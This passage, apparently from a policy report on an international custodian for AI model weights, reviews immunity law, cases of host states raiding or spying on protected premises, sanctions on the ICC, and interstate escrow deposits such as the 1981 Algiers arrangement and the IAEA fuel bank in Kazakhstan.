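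If Congress required everyone who holds a powerful AI model to give the government a copy, a custodian in the United States could ask a judge to interpret the law as Palmieri did. The argument would have a good chance if Congress had not considered the custodian, but Congress could defeat it by adding that the law covers international organisations despite any treaty. US courts would then have to enforce the statute even though the United States would be in breach of international law. Palmieri's ruling therefore protects a custodian mainly from general laws, and much less from a law aimed at the custodian.

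### Would paid custody be a commercial activity?

A custodian may also face private lawsuits, and in the United States its immunity from them could depend on whether it charges for its services. The main case is Jam v International Finance Corporation. The corporation is a development bank in Washington with 184 member countries, and in 2008 it lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Farmers, fishermen and a village near the plant sued the bank in 2015 over pollution.

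The bank relied on a 1945 US statute that gives international organisations "the same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. That immunity was almost absolute in 1945, but since 1952 American policy has let people sue foreign governments over commercial activities, and Congress wrote this exception into law in 1976. In February 2019 the Supreme Court held, by seven votes to one, that the immunity of organisations changes with that of governments (opinion published by FindLaw). Perkins and Pei (2019) note in *Jam v. International Finance Corp* that this reversed decades of precedent. An organisation can therefore lose part of its immunity even if the text that grants it does not change.

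Under American law, an activity is commercial if it is a type that private parties carry out in trade. Courts look at the nature of the activity, not its purpose. Storing files for a fee would probably qualify, even if the files serve a treaty, because cloud companies do it every day. Judging whether states comply with an arms agreement has no obvious private equivalent, so it would probably not be commercial. If the custodian did both under one contract, a court would have to decide which activity the lawsuit was mainly about.

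The lawsuit must also have a sufficient connection to the United States. The Indian plaintiffs lost because lower courts found that their case was essentially about a plant in India. A custodian with a vault on American soil would not have that defence. If it lost a company's model through carelessness, the company could probably sue.

The ruling does not, however, allow a search of the custodian's servers. The Supreme Court pointed out that the 1945 statute makes organisations' property immune from search in fixed terms, without reference to the immunity of governments. A plaintiff might therefore win damages and still have no right to search the servers. A greater danger is that the same statute lets the president withdraw or limit an organisation's immunities, so a custodian that relied on the statute alone could lose its protection through an executive order.

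The Court said organisations can avoid the default rule by writing wider immunity into their founding treaties, as the UN and the International Monetary Fund have done. In his dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer warned that this may not be enough, because American courts apply some treaty promises only after Congress passes a law to implement them. The custodian should therefore ask for full immunity in the treaty and for implementing legislation before any weights arrive. In return, it should offer arbitration to suppliers and depositors, who would otherwise have no way to bring a claim.

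### How a dispute reaches the International Court of Justice

Only states can sue or be sued at the ICJ, and both sides must have accepted its jurisdiction. Neither a custodian nor a company that had deposited a model could sue the host state there, but a depositor state could if the custody treaty allowed it. The UN cannot sue either, but the General Assembly, the Security Council and other authorised UN bodies may ask the Court for an advisory opinion. An independent custodian would not have that right.

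Advisory opinions are not normally binding, but the UN's 1946 convention on its immunities makes an exception. If the UN and a member state disagree about the convention, the UN may ask for an opinion that both must accept as decisive. It did so after several companies in Malaysia sued Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer whom the UN had appointed to report on the independence of judges. He had criticised the Malaysian courts in a magazine interview, and the companies claimed more than $100 million for defamation. The UN secretary-general declared that Cumaraswamy had spoken as part of his UN work and was therefore immune, but the Malaysian courts did not accept this declaration as final.

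In April 1999 the ICJ advised that Cumaraswamy was immune. It held that national courts must give the secretary-general's finding the greatest weight, may set it aside only for the most compelling reasons, and must decide on immunity at the start of a case. The Court told Malaysia to cover any costs that its courts had imposed on him. A Malaysian court applied the opinion in 2000, more than three years after the first lawsuit.

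A custodian's staff would benefit from the same presumption. If a local court ordered an engineer to reveal an encryption key, the director could certify that the key was part of the engineer's official work, and the court would have to consider that certificate before anything else. An independent custodian would need to write this rule into its own treaty, because the opinion interprets a UN convention and relies on the secretary-general's role. The treaty could extend the rule to things, letting the director certify that a file was part of the archives.

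The ICJ addressed the UN's immunities again on 22 October 2025, in an advisory opinion on Israel's obligations towards the UN in the occupied Palestinian territory. It advised that Israel must respect the immunity of UN property from interference and the inviolability of UN premises, including those of UNRWA, the agency for Palestinian refugees. The General Assembly had asked what Israel's obligations were, so the opinion did not rule on compensation. Israel rejected the opinion.

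The advisory opinion supports a custodian's legal position by confirming that a government must respect an organisation's immunities even if it strongly distrusts the organisation. But it offers little remedy because it isn't binding. To get a binding result, a depositor would need a treaty clause that let it sue the host or, if the custodian belonged to the UN, one that made advisory opinions decisive.

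### Why a ruling cannot bring back copied data

A state that breaks international law must stop the breach and make full reparation, by restoring the earlier situation where possible and otherwise by paying compensation or acknowledging the wrong. A host could reopen the building and let the staff back in, but it could not make a copied model secret again. Compensation would be hard to calculate, because the loss might be the other side's new ability to cheat on a treaty. Even if a tribunal set an amount, the host might consider the model worth the money.

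A host could also copy the weights in minutes, long before a court gave its opinion. Even the PLO opinion, which was unusually quick, took eight weeks from the request. The Cumaraswamy opinion took almost nine months and the 2025 opinion about ten.

The ICJ can issue binding interim orders while a case is pending, and it has done so for seized data. In December 2013, Australian intelligence officers searched the Canberra office of a lawyer for Timor-Leste and took documents and electronic data about an arbitration between the two countries. Timor-Leste sued two weeks later. In March 2014, the Court ordered Australia to keep the material sealed and make sure nobody used it to Timor-Leste's disadvantage. Australia returned the material in 2015.

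Before the order, Timor-Leste had to rely on Australia's assurances that officials would not read the files, and it could not easily check whether they had. But it knew about the search from the start, unlike a depositor whose model the host had secretly copied.

This limits what we can learn from court rulings about the risk to weights. A dispute reaches a judge only if someone noticed the interference, could identify the government responsible and had a court to go to. Rulings are good evidence of how courts interpret treaties, but not of how often governments obey them. Even in the PLO case, where the mission stayed open, the United States followed its own judge's reading of an American statute and never entered the arbitration that the ICJ said it was obliged to enter.

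## How hosts have treated protected premises and data

Governments have interfered with legally protected buildings and files in three ways. Open interference is visible to everyone, as when police break into an embassy. Covert interference is secret, as when an intelligence service copies files or listens to conversations. Indirect interference leaves the building alone but cuts off the money, software, electricity or staff that the people inside need. A host that wanted to control a model could try any of these, and another state could try the last two without sending anyone to the host's territory.

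### Forced entry in Tehran and Quito

On 4 November 1979, several hundred Iranian students climbed into the US embassy compound in Tehran and took the staff hostage. They demanded that the United States hand over the deposed Shah for trial. Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, soon endorsed the takeover, and his supporters called the embassy a "den of spies". The last 52 hostages left on 20 January 1981, after 444 days.

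When students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, its staff had only a few hours to destroy their files. They burned or pulverised some, but one of their shredders only cut the paper into long strips. The students pieced many of these documents together by hand and published them in dozens of volumes. Iran never returned the files or the compound, although the ICJ had ordered it to. Staff at a weights vault could make its contents unreadable much faster if the disks were encrypted, because they would need to destroy only a short key.

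Iran suffered heavily for taking over the U.S. embassy. Ten days after the takeover, the United States froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets, and in April 1980 it broke off diplomatic relations, which the two countries have never restored. When the hostages left, Iran received only about $2.9 billion in cash, because American banks and other claimants had a prior claim to much of the rest.

Ecuador's police forced their way into Mexico's embassy in Quito on 5 April 2024 to arrest Jorge Glas, a former vice-president whom Ecuadorian courts had convicted of corruption. He had been living in the embassy since December, and Mexico had granted him asylum hours before the raid. Ecuador's government argued that Mexico had abused the embassy's privileges by sheltering a convicted criminal, and that he was about to flee.

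Mexico broke off relations with Ecuador over the raid on its embassy and sued at the ICJ. Only Ecuador voted against the Organization of American States' condemnation of the raid. But Glas went back to prison, and a year later Ecuadorian voters re-elected Daniel Noboa, the president who had authorised the operation. The timing of the raid matters for weights because a host that has tolerated a vault for years may act quickly if it learns that something it wants is about to leave the country. A custodian should therefore not announce a transfer in advance unless the treaty requires it.

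### The UN offices in Sana'a

The Houthi movement controls Yemen's capital, Sana'a, and much of the north, although few states recognise it as Yemen's government. In late January 2026 its forces entered at least six unstaffed UN offices in the city and removed most of the telecommunications equipment and several vehicles, according to AP's *The UN says Yemen's Houthis removed its assets, equipment in latest restrictions* (2026). The UN said it had brought the equipment into Yemen with the necessary permissions. The Houthis gave no reason for taking it. They had justified earlier raids by accusing UN staff of espionage, which the UN denies. Al Jazeera's Arabic news site reports that they accuse dozens of detained staff of spying for Israel.

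The Houthis also hold the UN's employees. In November 2026 they were detaining 70 current and five former staff, according to The New Arab's *UN accused of failing to protect Yemeni staff after employee dies*. They had released two in October. News came on 31 October that Mohamed Ibrahim al-Shami, who worked for the UN human rights office, had died in custody after more than two years without a family visit. In early November the Houthis broadcast a video of another detained employee making what the UN called a "visibly forced statement", according to Yeni Şafak's *UN condemns Houthi video of detained staff 'forced statement'*. The UN's relief chief travelled to Yemen on 25 November to ask again for the release of about 70 people (his statement is in Xinhua's *Senior UN official calls for release of UN staff detained in Yemen*, 2026). There was no sign of a general release by early December.

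The World Food Programme decided in January to close its operation in Houthi areas, eliminating 365 jobs. Those areas account for about 70% of Yemen's humanitarian needs, so civilians suffer most of the harm from the Houthis' actions.

No depositor would put a vault in Sana'a today, but the UN opened its mission there under an earlier government, before the Houthis took the city by force in 2014. Depositors who choose a host for its present government also take a risk on whoever might replace it. The custodian's local engineers would face the greatest personal risk, since they may have nowhere else to go. A captured engineer may also know how to get into a machine that the new rulers have taken.

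### UNRWA's compound in East Jerusalem

UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, had its headquarters in East Jerusalem. Israel considers the area part of its territory, while the UN and most countries consider it occupied. In October 2024 Israel's parliament banned the agency from operating in the country, and by early 2025 its staff had left the headquarters on Israel's orders.

The city of Jerusalem then raided the site over a claimed 11 million shekels in property tax, which UNRWA says it does not owe, according to The Straits Times' *Israel demolishes buildings in UN Palestinian agency's East Jerusalem compound*. News Ghana's *Israel Demolishes UNRWA Headquarters in East Jerusalem After Legislative Ban* reports that in December 2025 parliament passed laws that banned supplying water and electricity to the agency's properties and allowed the state to reclaim the land. On 20 January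 2026, three months after the ICJ had advised that UN premises there were inviolable, Israeli bulldozers demolished several large buildings.

Israel accuses UNRWA employees of belonging to Hamas and of taking part in its attack on 7 October 2023. The agency dismissed several of them but said Israel had not provided evidence for all its allegations. Israel had ordered UNRWA to stop working at the compound. The Israeli foreign ministry gave a narrower reason for the demolition, saying that the compound had no immunity because the state owned the land and UNRWA no longer worked there.

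The National's *Israel swoops on UNRWA training centre in East Jerusalem* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ordered a raid on UNRWA's training centre on 25 August. Two days later, a senior UNRWA official said Israel had seized the agency's last major facility in Jerusalem, according to Middle East Monitor's *Israel seized refugee agency’s last major facility in Jerusalem* (2026). UNRWA also accused the city of taking over its facilities in the Shuafat district, but the city disputes this and plans to open schools at the site, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UNRWA accuses Jerusalem of seizing Shuafat facilities amid property dispute*.

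A host could use the same sequence against a weights vault. It could ban the custodian's work, cut off the electricity, declare the building disused and send in officers to clear it. The host could then invoke the principle of functional necessity against the custodian, arguing that an organisation without a function needs no protection. A treaty can prevent this by stating that the vault stays inviolable even if the custodian has stopped working, for whatever reason.

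The consequences for hosts that interfered openly have depended largely on who could retaliate. The United States could freeze billions of dollars, and Mexico could at least withdraw its diplomats. The UN could condemn Israel and the Houthis, but it has no market to close to them and holds none of their assets. An independent custodian would be just as weak, so it would have to rely on its depositors to retaliate for a breach.

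### Spying on the United Nations

Several operations against the UN have become public, including some by the United States, the host of its headquarters.

| When it happened | What happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | The US National Security Agency (NSA) asked its British counterpart to help monitor Security Council delegations before an expected vote on Iraq | Katharine Gun, a British translator, leaked the request |
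| Found in 2004 | Somebody hid a listening device in a meeting room at the UN's Geneva offices | Workers found it during renovations |
| July 2009 | The US State Department asked its diplomats to collect UN officials' passwords and encryption keys, among other information | WikiLeaks published the instruction in 2010 |
| Summer 2012 | The NSA broke the encryption of the UN's internal video conferences | *Der Spiegel* reported it in 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden had leaked |

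According to *Der Spiegel*, the number of UN communications that the NSA could decrypt rose from 12 to 458 in about three weeks. The decryption required no forced entry, and the UN's work continued as usual. A host that wanted to keep the depositors' trust would probably copy weights in the same way.

The consequences for the United States were slight. After the 2013 report, it assured the UN that it was not monitoring the organization's communications and would not do so in future, but the assurance did not cover the past. The UN stayed in New York. Britain charged Gun under its secrecy law and then dropped the case. Nobody has publicly established who planted the device in Geneva, so it is not evidence against the Swiss government, but it does show that being in a neutral country did not protect the UN from spying.

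### Crypto AG and what Swiss neutrality was worth

Crypto AG made cipher machines in the Swiss town of Zug and sold them to some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm*. In 1970 the US Central Intelligence Agency and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. Crypto AG exported some machines with encryption weak enough for its owners to break. The BND left in 1993, and the CIA continued alone.

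GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), an inquiry by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 who owned Crypto AG. The service began collecting technical details and customer lists so it could break the company's weak machines itself. In the early 2000s it secured regular access to this information with American consent. The committee concluded that the Swiss and the Americans had been cooperating and that the Swiss authorities therefore shared responsibility for what the company did.

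Swiss ministers did not know, and inside the service only its head and one or two others did. When the Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995, the service told them it had no indication that foreign intelligence services were behind the company. In 2017 the director of the successor agency refused to accept a written note on the subject. The defence minister first learned of the connection in August 2019, months before journalists published the story.

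According to the report, companies and organisations in Switzerland benefit abroad from the country's neutral image, which makes a Swiss company attractive to foreign intelligence services as a cover. Swiss law lets the country's intelligence agency and a foreign service jointly use a company in Switzerland to gather information about other countries. The committee wanted ministers to weigh the political consequences first, but it did not call for a ban. It also noted that the law does not require the agency to treat all foreign states equally.

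Experts disagree about whether the affair broke the law of neutrality. Swissinfo quotes Oliver Diggelmann, an expert on international law in Zurich, who considers it a clear violation because Switzerland helped one state spy on its potential enemies. The political scientist Laurent Goetschel says the question matters only if the authorities knew. That depends largely on whether a few intelligence chiefs count as "the authorities".

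The legal dispute matters less to depositors than the risk that ministers don't know what their own intelligence service is doing. A foreign minister could sign a custody treaty in good faith while a few officials helped one depositor's spies to read the model. Even a host that is hostile to no one might want to stay on good terms with a powerful ally and receive some of the resulting intelligence, as Switzerland did.

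The comparison is limited because Crypto AG was a private manufacturer without any inviolability, and its customers took the machines home, so no Swiss official had to enter a protected building. Crypto AG most closely resembles a supplier to a weights vault. A depositor can reasonably worry about who really owns the company that makes the vault's servers or encryption devices.

The Swiss authorities protected themselves by testing the equipment they bought, and the committee found that Crypto AG had never supplied them with weak machines. It added that only a state with its own codebreaking expertise can do such testing. Each depositor should therefore be able to send its own specialists to examine the vault's hardware, without relying on a certificate from the host.

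Switzerland suffered little. Companies that had taken over parts of Crypto AG's business suffered much of the harm, because the government suspended their export licences, a step the committee considered unjustified.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. It has a headquarters agreement with the Netherlands, and the Dutch government has defended the court. The United States, which is not a member, has still disrupted its work from abroad.

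In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order that allowed sanctions over the International Criminal Court's attempts to prosecute Americans or citizens of certain allies, including Israel. By October 2026 the United States had sanctioned 17 people under the order, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. On 9 October it sanctioned the court itself, freezing any court property in the United States or in American hands and prohibiting Americans from supplying the court with money, goods or services without a licence.

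The US government's stated reason is that the International Criminal Court (ICC) has no jurisdiction over nationals of states that never joined it. Gulf News' *US sanctions on ICC* quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as warning, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC".

The full effect is still to come, because a temporary licence allows most dealings until 7 April 2027. According to Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026), the State Department said that the licence gives member states time to address American concerns and that the department can adjust it depending on the results. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls this an ultimatum that would let Washington decide whom the court may prosecute.

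Individual officials felt the effects first. The Independent's *Cut off by their banks and even iced out by Alexa* reports that the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had his bank accounts closed, that Judge Kimberly Prost immediately lost access to her credit cards, and that Microsoft cancelled Khan's court email address. Microsoft denies cancelling the address, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*.

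An official of the International Criminal Court (ICC) estimated that over 90% of the court's work relied directly or indirectly on American companies at the start of 2025, according to the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026). The court has since replaced Microsoft's office software with the German open-source product openDesk. It has also stopped relying on the dollar and US banks, and now works with only a few banks that will process its payments without American links, according to UNN's *The ICC called on the European Commission to urgently determine its position*.

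The ICC's most urgent problem is money. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* reports that the court paid part of its staff's 2026 salaries in advance and that Japan, its largest contributor, paid its annual dues early. Diplomats are considering whether the European Central Bank could handle the court's funds and hope for a solution by mid-February. Amnesty International and the International Federation for Human Rights argue that the bank's statute already allows it to deal with international organisations, according to Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From ‘Financial Strangulation’ by Trump*.

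The host state has limited power to protect the court from foreign sanctions. The Netherlands asked the European Commission to prepare the EU's blocking statute, which can prohibit European companies from obeying certain foreign sanctions. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the Commission to activate it before the licence expires. James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher at the Asser Institute, doubts it would work, because most companies would rather pay an EU fine than risk losing access to the American financial system. On 2 December the EU declared its support for the court but announced no specific protection (ABC Color, *La UE se declara dispuesta a adoptar “todas las medidas necesarias”*, 2026). The Dutch foreign minister has since asked the other member states to prepare their own measures (The Hague Insider, *Netherlands urges ICC member states to unite against US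 sanctions*, 2026).

The sanctions may also change what the court is allowed to do. Infokava, citing AP, reports that diplomats circulated proposals to limit its jurisdiction, including ending its power to prosecute sitting heads of state. The United States risks losing some business as European governments look for alternatives to American software. Peter Harrell, a sanctions expert at Georgetown University, thinks Washington is aware of this risk, because it issued a separate licence for services such as email and web hosting.

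Sanctions of this kind threaten access to the weights more than their secrecy, because they would not give anyone a copy of a model. Even if the vault in the host state were untouched, the custodian's bank could refuse to pay the electricity bill and its chip supplier could stop sending spare parts. An outside state could also threaten sanctions to demand that a body checking treaty compliance ignore that state's laboratories. A custodian would be safer with software it can maintain without the seller's help, a stock of spare parts, at least a year's running costs paid in advance and an account at the host's central bank.

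A host can also apply indirect pressure. The ICC's members moved their 2026 annual meeting from New York to The Hague because of the sanctions and American visa restrictions. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, and the UN General Assembly moved to Geneva to hear him. A host might also refuse visas to a custodian's inspectors, so the treaty should guarantee them.

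### Hosts that respected protected premises

The UN has had offices in Geneva since 1946 and its permanent headquarters in New York since the early 1950s. The International Atomic Energy Agency has been in Vienna since 1957. There is no well-known case of a host's police forcing their way in to search any of these premises, even during the worst crises of the Cold War.

Some hosts stayed out of protected premises even when they had strong reasons to enter. In April 1984 someone inside the Libyan embassy in London shot and killed a British police officer, Yvonne Fletcher. Police surrounded the building for 11 days, then let everyone inside leave the country. Communist Hungary left Cardinal József Mindszenty, whom it had sentenced to life imprisonment, in the US embassy in Budapest for 15 years. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, spent almost seven years in Ecuador's embassy in London,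 and British police arrested him there in 2019 only after Ecuador invited them in.

Reciprocity explains much of this restraint. Britain had diplomats in Tripoli in 1984, and Libya could have retaliated against them. A custodian has no embassies to retaliate with, although its depositors may have some in the host's territory.

A rule against police entry does not guarantee independence either, because the head of an institution can let police in. In 1953, during the American campaign against suspected communists, the UN's first secretary-general, Trygve Lie, let FBI agents work inside the New York headquarters and fingerprint American staff. His successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, made them leave later that year. The agents did not have to force their way in because Lie had consented, which is one more reason to require the depositors' agreement before a custodian's director can waive its protection.

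Hosts have also defended organisations against other states. In April 2018 four Russian military intelligence officers parked a car beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with equipment in the boot for breaking into its Wi-Fi network. The OPCW was then examining the nerve agent used against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Dutch military intelligence, working with Britain, caught the men on 13 April, seized their equipment and expelled them. The Dutch government published the details in October, and Russia called the visit routine.

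The operation is good evidence that a capable host can protect an organisation from outsiders. It is much weaker evidence of how the Netherlands would behave if it wanted something from the OPCW itself, because the Dutch government's interests matched the organisation's in this case. A service that can find a hidden antenna outside a building could also place one there.

### Why nobody can calculate a breach rate

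The cases above cannot show how often hosts break their promises, because they came to light in very uneven ways. A reliable rate, such as one breach per 1,000 years of hosting, would help depositors compare countries and decide how many safeguards to buy.

Forced entries make headlines around the world, but thousands of embassies and hundreds of international organisations operate without incident, which is rarely reported. A list of famous breaches therefore makes open interference look far more common than it is.

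With covert interference, the error runs in the opposite direction, because public cases undercount it. Suppose three cases of host spying have become public. If half of all such operations eventually come out, there were probably about six. If only one in 20 comes out, there were about 60. The three known cases are not enough to choose between these estimates, because the share of operations that stayed secret is unknown.

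The known cases came to light largely by chance. Three of the four UN operations in the table became public through leaks, and the fourth through building work. Crypto AG's foreign ownership remained officially unconfirmed for about 50 years. The records an inquiry would need may also be gone, since the Swiss committee found that the intelligence agency had improperly destroyed files on its exchanges with foreign services between 2011 and 2014.

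Private organisations with good security also find intrusions late. In January 2022 the ICRC discovered hackers who had been inside its systems for 70 days and had reached the personal data of more than 515,000 people. It has not publicly identified the hackers.

Known scandals are also a poor way to compare hosts. Much of the evidence of American and Swiss spying exists because employees leaked documents, newspapers could print them and a parliament could investigate. A state without a free press or independent oversight may have a cleaner public record because nobody there could expose what its intelligence services did.

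## Deposits that adversaries have placed with third parties

States have sometimes left money, gold or uranium with a third party because neither side trusted the other to hold it. The usual arrangement is an escrow, in which the third party keeps an asset and hands it over only after an agreed event. House buyers often pay this way, leaving the money with a lawyer until the seller signs over the house. Escrows between states resemble a weights depository more closely than Russia's reserves or Venezuela's gold do, because the parties expected trouble from each other and wrote the release rules to deal with it.

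### The hostage escrow of January 1981

By late 1980 the United States wanted its 52 hostages back from Tehran, and Iran wanted the assets that Washington had frozen after the embassy takeover. Neither would deliver first. Algeria carried proposals between them, and each government gave its promises to Algeria instead of to the other. The Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) and the agreements attached to it set out the exchange in four steps:

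1. The United States moves Iranian cash, securities and gold to the Bank of England, into accounts in the name of Algeria's central bank.
2. Once the accounts hold $7.955 billion, including about 51 tonnes of gold, Iran lets the hostages leave.
3. The Algerian government certifies that all 52 have safely left Iran.
4. Algeria's central bank orders the Bank of England to pay out.

Until Algeria certified the hostages' departure, either side could cancel on 72 hours' notice. If the United States gave notice, the payment still went ahead if Algeria certified the departure within those 72 hours. Otherwise, everything went back to the United States. These terms prevented the United States from cancelling while the hostages' plane was in the air and Iran from keeping both the hostages and the money.

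Algeria decided on the release of the assets and the Bank of England kept the accounts, so no single government did both. The US government, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the central banks of Iran and Algeria signed the escrow agreement, and any change to it needed the written consent of all four. The agreement created no new immunity in Britain, but it preserved whatever immunity Algeria's central bank already had. This mattered if a creditor of Iran went to court in London, because the account was in Algeria's name and British law has shielded the property of foreign central banks from enforcement since 1978.

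The escrow worked. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986) recorded that the United States moved the assets to London on 20 January 1981 and that the hostages flew out the same day on Algerian aircraft. About $3.67 billion then went to New York to repay loans from international groups of banks, $1.42 billion stayed in escrow to cover disputed debts, and Iran received the rest.

American courts could still have blocked the second half of the bargain after the hostages were home. The United States had promised to transfer Iran's deposits in banks on American soil within six months, but American companies had obtained court orders against many of those deposits. The president cancelled the orders, and a company challenged his power to do so. The US Supreme Court ruled for the government in *Dames & Moore v Regan* on 2 July 1981, 17 days before the deadline.

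### The security account in the Netherlands

Half of the money from those American deposits went to Iran. The other half went into a security account until the account held $1 billion. The account existed to pay Americans who won claims against Iran before a new tribunal in The Hague. If the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to top it up.

A subsidiary of the Dutch central bank held the account, again in the name of Algeria's central bank. The United States and the Netherlands agreed on its legal protection in an exchange of diplomatic notes, published in the Tractatenblad as *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden* (1981). No creditor could attach the money in either country. The two Dutch banks were immune from lawsuits over their part in the arrangement, and neither country would enforce a foreign judgment against them on that subject. The banks could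 not invest the money in the United States or Iran. In a separate exchange, also published in the Tractatenblad, the Netherlands gave Algeria's central bank immunity from Dutch courts, though it could face a counterclaim if it sued there.

The American notes contain only eight articles and took effect the day the two governments exchanged them, whereas the Red Cross agreement with Luxembourg took 15 months to enter into force. A custodian with one narrow task may be able to get adequate protection quickly if the host is willing.

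Neither Britain nor the Netherlands took the deposits, even when the US Navy fought Iranian forces in the Gulf and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Some of the money was still in London after 15 years, when a settlement filed with the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996) provided for moving what was left in one of the London accounts to the security account. Iran did not top up the security account when its balance fell below $500 million in 1992, and in 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had broken its obligation.

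### Iran's $6 billion in Qatar

Iran fared much worse with a later deposit, which came from oil sales to South Korea. *Iranian source says US has agreed to release frozen Iranian assets* dates the original freeze to 2018, when President Trump reimposed sanctions. Thomas (2023) told a US congressional committee that foreign banks restrict such funds to avoid US secondary sanctions, which penalize foreigners who deal with Iran, although many observers describe the funds as blocked by the United States.

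In September 2023 Iran freed five Americans. In return, the United States granted clemency to five Iranians and allowed Iran's $6 billion in South Korea to move to restricted accounts in Qatar, according to USIP's *Iran-US Prisoner Swap*. The New Arab's *The story of Iran's $6 billion frozen in Qatar, explained amid uncertainty* (2026) reports that both sides accepted Qatar because it had mediated between them, and that South Korea was eager to be rid of the money and the political pressure that came with it.

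The release rule gave Iran little control over the money. OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, set up a "humanitarian channel" for food, farm goods, medicine and medical devices, and stressed that the channel lifted no sanctions. Under the Treasury's guidance, no money could go to Iran's government or to Iranian companies (Baker McKenzie, *OFAC establishes new humanitarian channel in Qatar*). Six days before the swap, the State Department said that the United States could freeze the money again if necessary (Business Recorder, *US will have ability to freeze Iranian funds transferred to Qatar*, 2023).

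Hamas, an ally of Iran, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. *U.S. and Qatar Deny Iran Access to $6 Billion From Prisoner Deal* (Crowley and Rappeport, 2023) reports that five days later the United States and Qatar agreed to refuse Iran's requests for the $6 billion. The US Treasury had been reviewing requests case by case, and Iran had not spent any of the money. Iran International reported that the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, did not confirm the agreement but said the United States kept the right to freeze the funds. Iran's UN mission disputed that the funds had been newly blocked. The five Americans had been freed 24 days before the agreement, so Iran could no longer withhold its side of the exchange.

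Iran appears not to have received the $6 billion as of early December 2026. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to lead to a settlement. Later that month The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted an unnamed US official who said that Qatar planned to release the money to buy American food for Iranians. The next day Qatar's foreign ministry said that none of it had reached Tehran, and the ministry has repeatedly insisted that Qatar cannot decide alone. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that the June agreement soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz and that talks were still deadlocked on 1 December.

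The money has become a bargaining chip. In October, the Iranian news site Tabnak quoted the Qatari foreign ministry's spokesman as calling it a key incentive in the talks. Reports that month described a plan by Qatar and Pakistan to exchange money for unannounced nuclear inspections, but they disagreed about the amount. Weiss (2026), in *Qatar, Pakistan propose releasing $6 billion to Iran*, wrote that Iran would receive about $6 billion in interest, while Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD ile İran arasında 6 milyar dolarlık gizli pazarlık! Pakistan devreye girdi* reported that the $6 billion would stay in Qatar and Iran would get only the interest. The Turkish version is more plausible, because $6 billion could not have earned another $6 billion in three years. By early November, Qatar was trying to trade the funds for the reopening of the strait, according to Adevărul's *Qatarul dorește să deblocheze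 active iraniene*, which cites The Guardian.

Qatar now has a grievance against Iran, the depositor. On 18 March 2026 Iranian strikes hit Qatar's natural gas facilities around Ras Laffan, and Qatar ordered Iran's military and security attachés to leave within 24 hours, according to Gulf News' *Tehran summons Qatar envoy over sovereignty violation claims* (2026). The New Arab mentions American discussions about using frozen Iranian assets to compensate Gulf states for war damage. There is no report that Qatar has taken any of the money, but both sides chose Qatar for its neutrality, and within three years it had a motive to take it. No treaty that would make these accounts inviolable has become public.

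The withholding is hard to call a breach of the published terms, since the United States had said in advance that it could refreeze the money. Iran had accepted terms under which its adversary could refuse every payment. A depositor of weights would be in the same position if the custodian needed another depositor's approval each time it ran the model.

### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a reserve of nuclear fuel that it stores indefinitely in Kazakhstan. A country that has nuclear power plants but cannot enrich uranium depends on foreign suppliers, who might cut it off for political reasons. If it responds by building its own enrichment plant, that plant could also make material for bombs. The reserve is meant to give such a country one less reason to build one.

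The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) fuel bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill the core of one large reactor, at a metals plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. Donors contributed about $150 million, a third of it from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed the host agreement in August 2015, and the uranium arrived in late 2019.

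The IAEA owns the uranium, while Kazakhstan stores and guards it. The agency's general immunities protect its property from search, requisition and confiscation. Russia keeps its own reserve for IAEA members at Angarsk in Siberia, and owns that uranium until it releases the material at the agency's request. Russia could therefore refuse a delivery without taking anyone else's property, whereas Kazakhstan would be keeping uranium that belongs to the IAEA.

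Kazakhstan is landlocked, so it can't guarantee by itself that the uranium stored there can leave. The IAEA signed transit agreements with Russia in 2015 and China in 2017. With two routes out, neither neighbour could easily trap the uranium alone. Weights can leave by cable, but a custodian would still need neighbours that let its data traffic and replacement chips through.

A country must meet several conditions before it can buy from the reserve:

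- Its supply of fuel has failed, and it cannot get more on the market or from another government
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA in force
- The IAEA has found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and its board is not considering any safeguards problem involving the country

The country also pays the market price in advance. The IAEA's board approved these conditions in 2010 so that the director general could apply them without a new political debate about each buyer. The conditions still leave some room for judgement, especially over whether a country has tried every other supplier.

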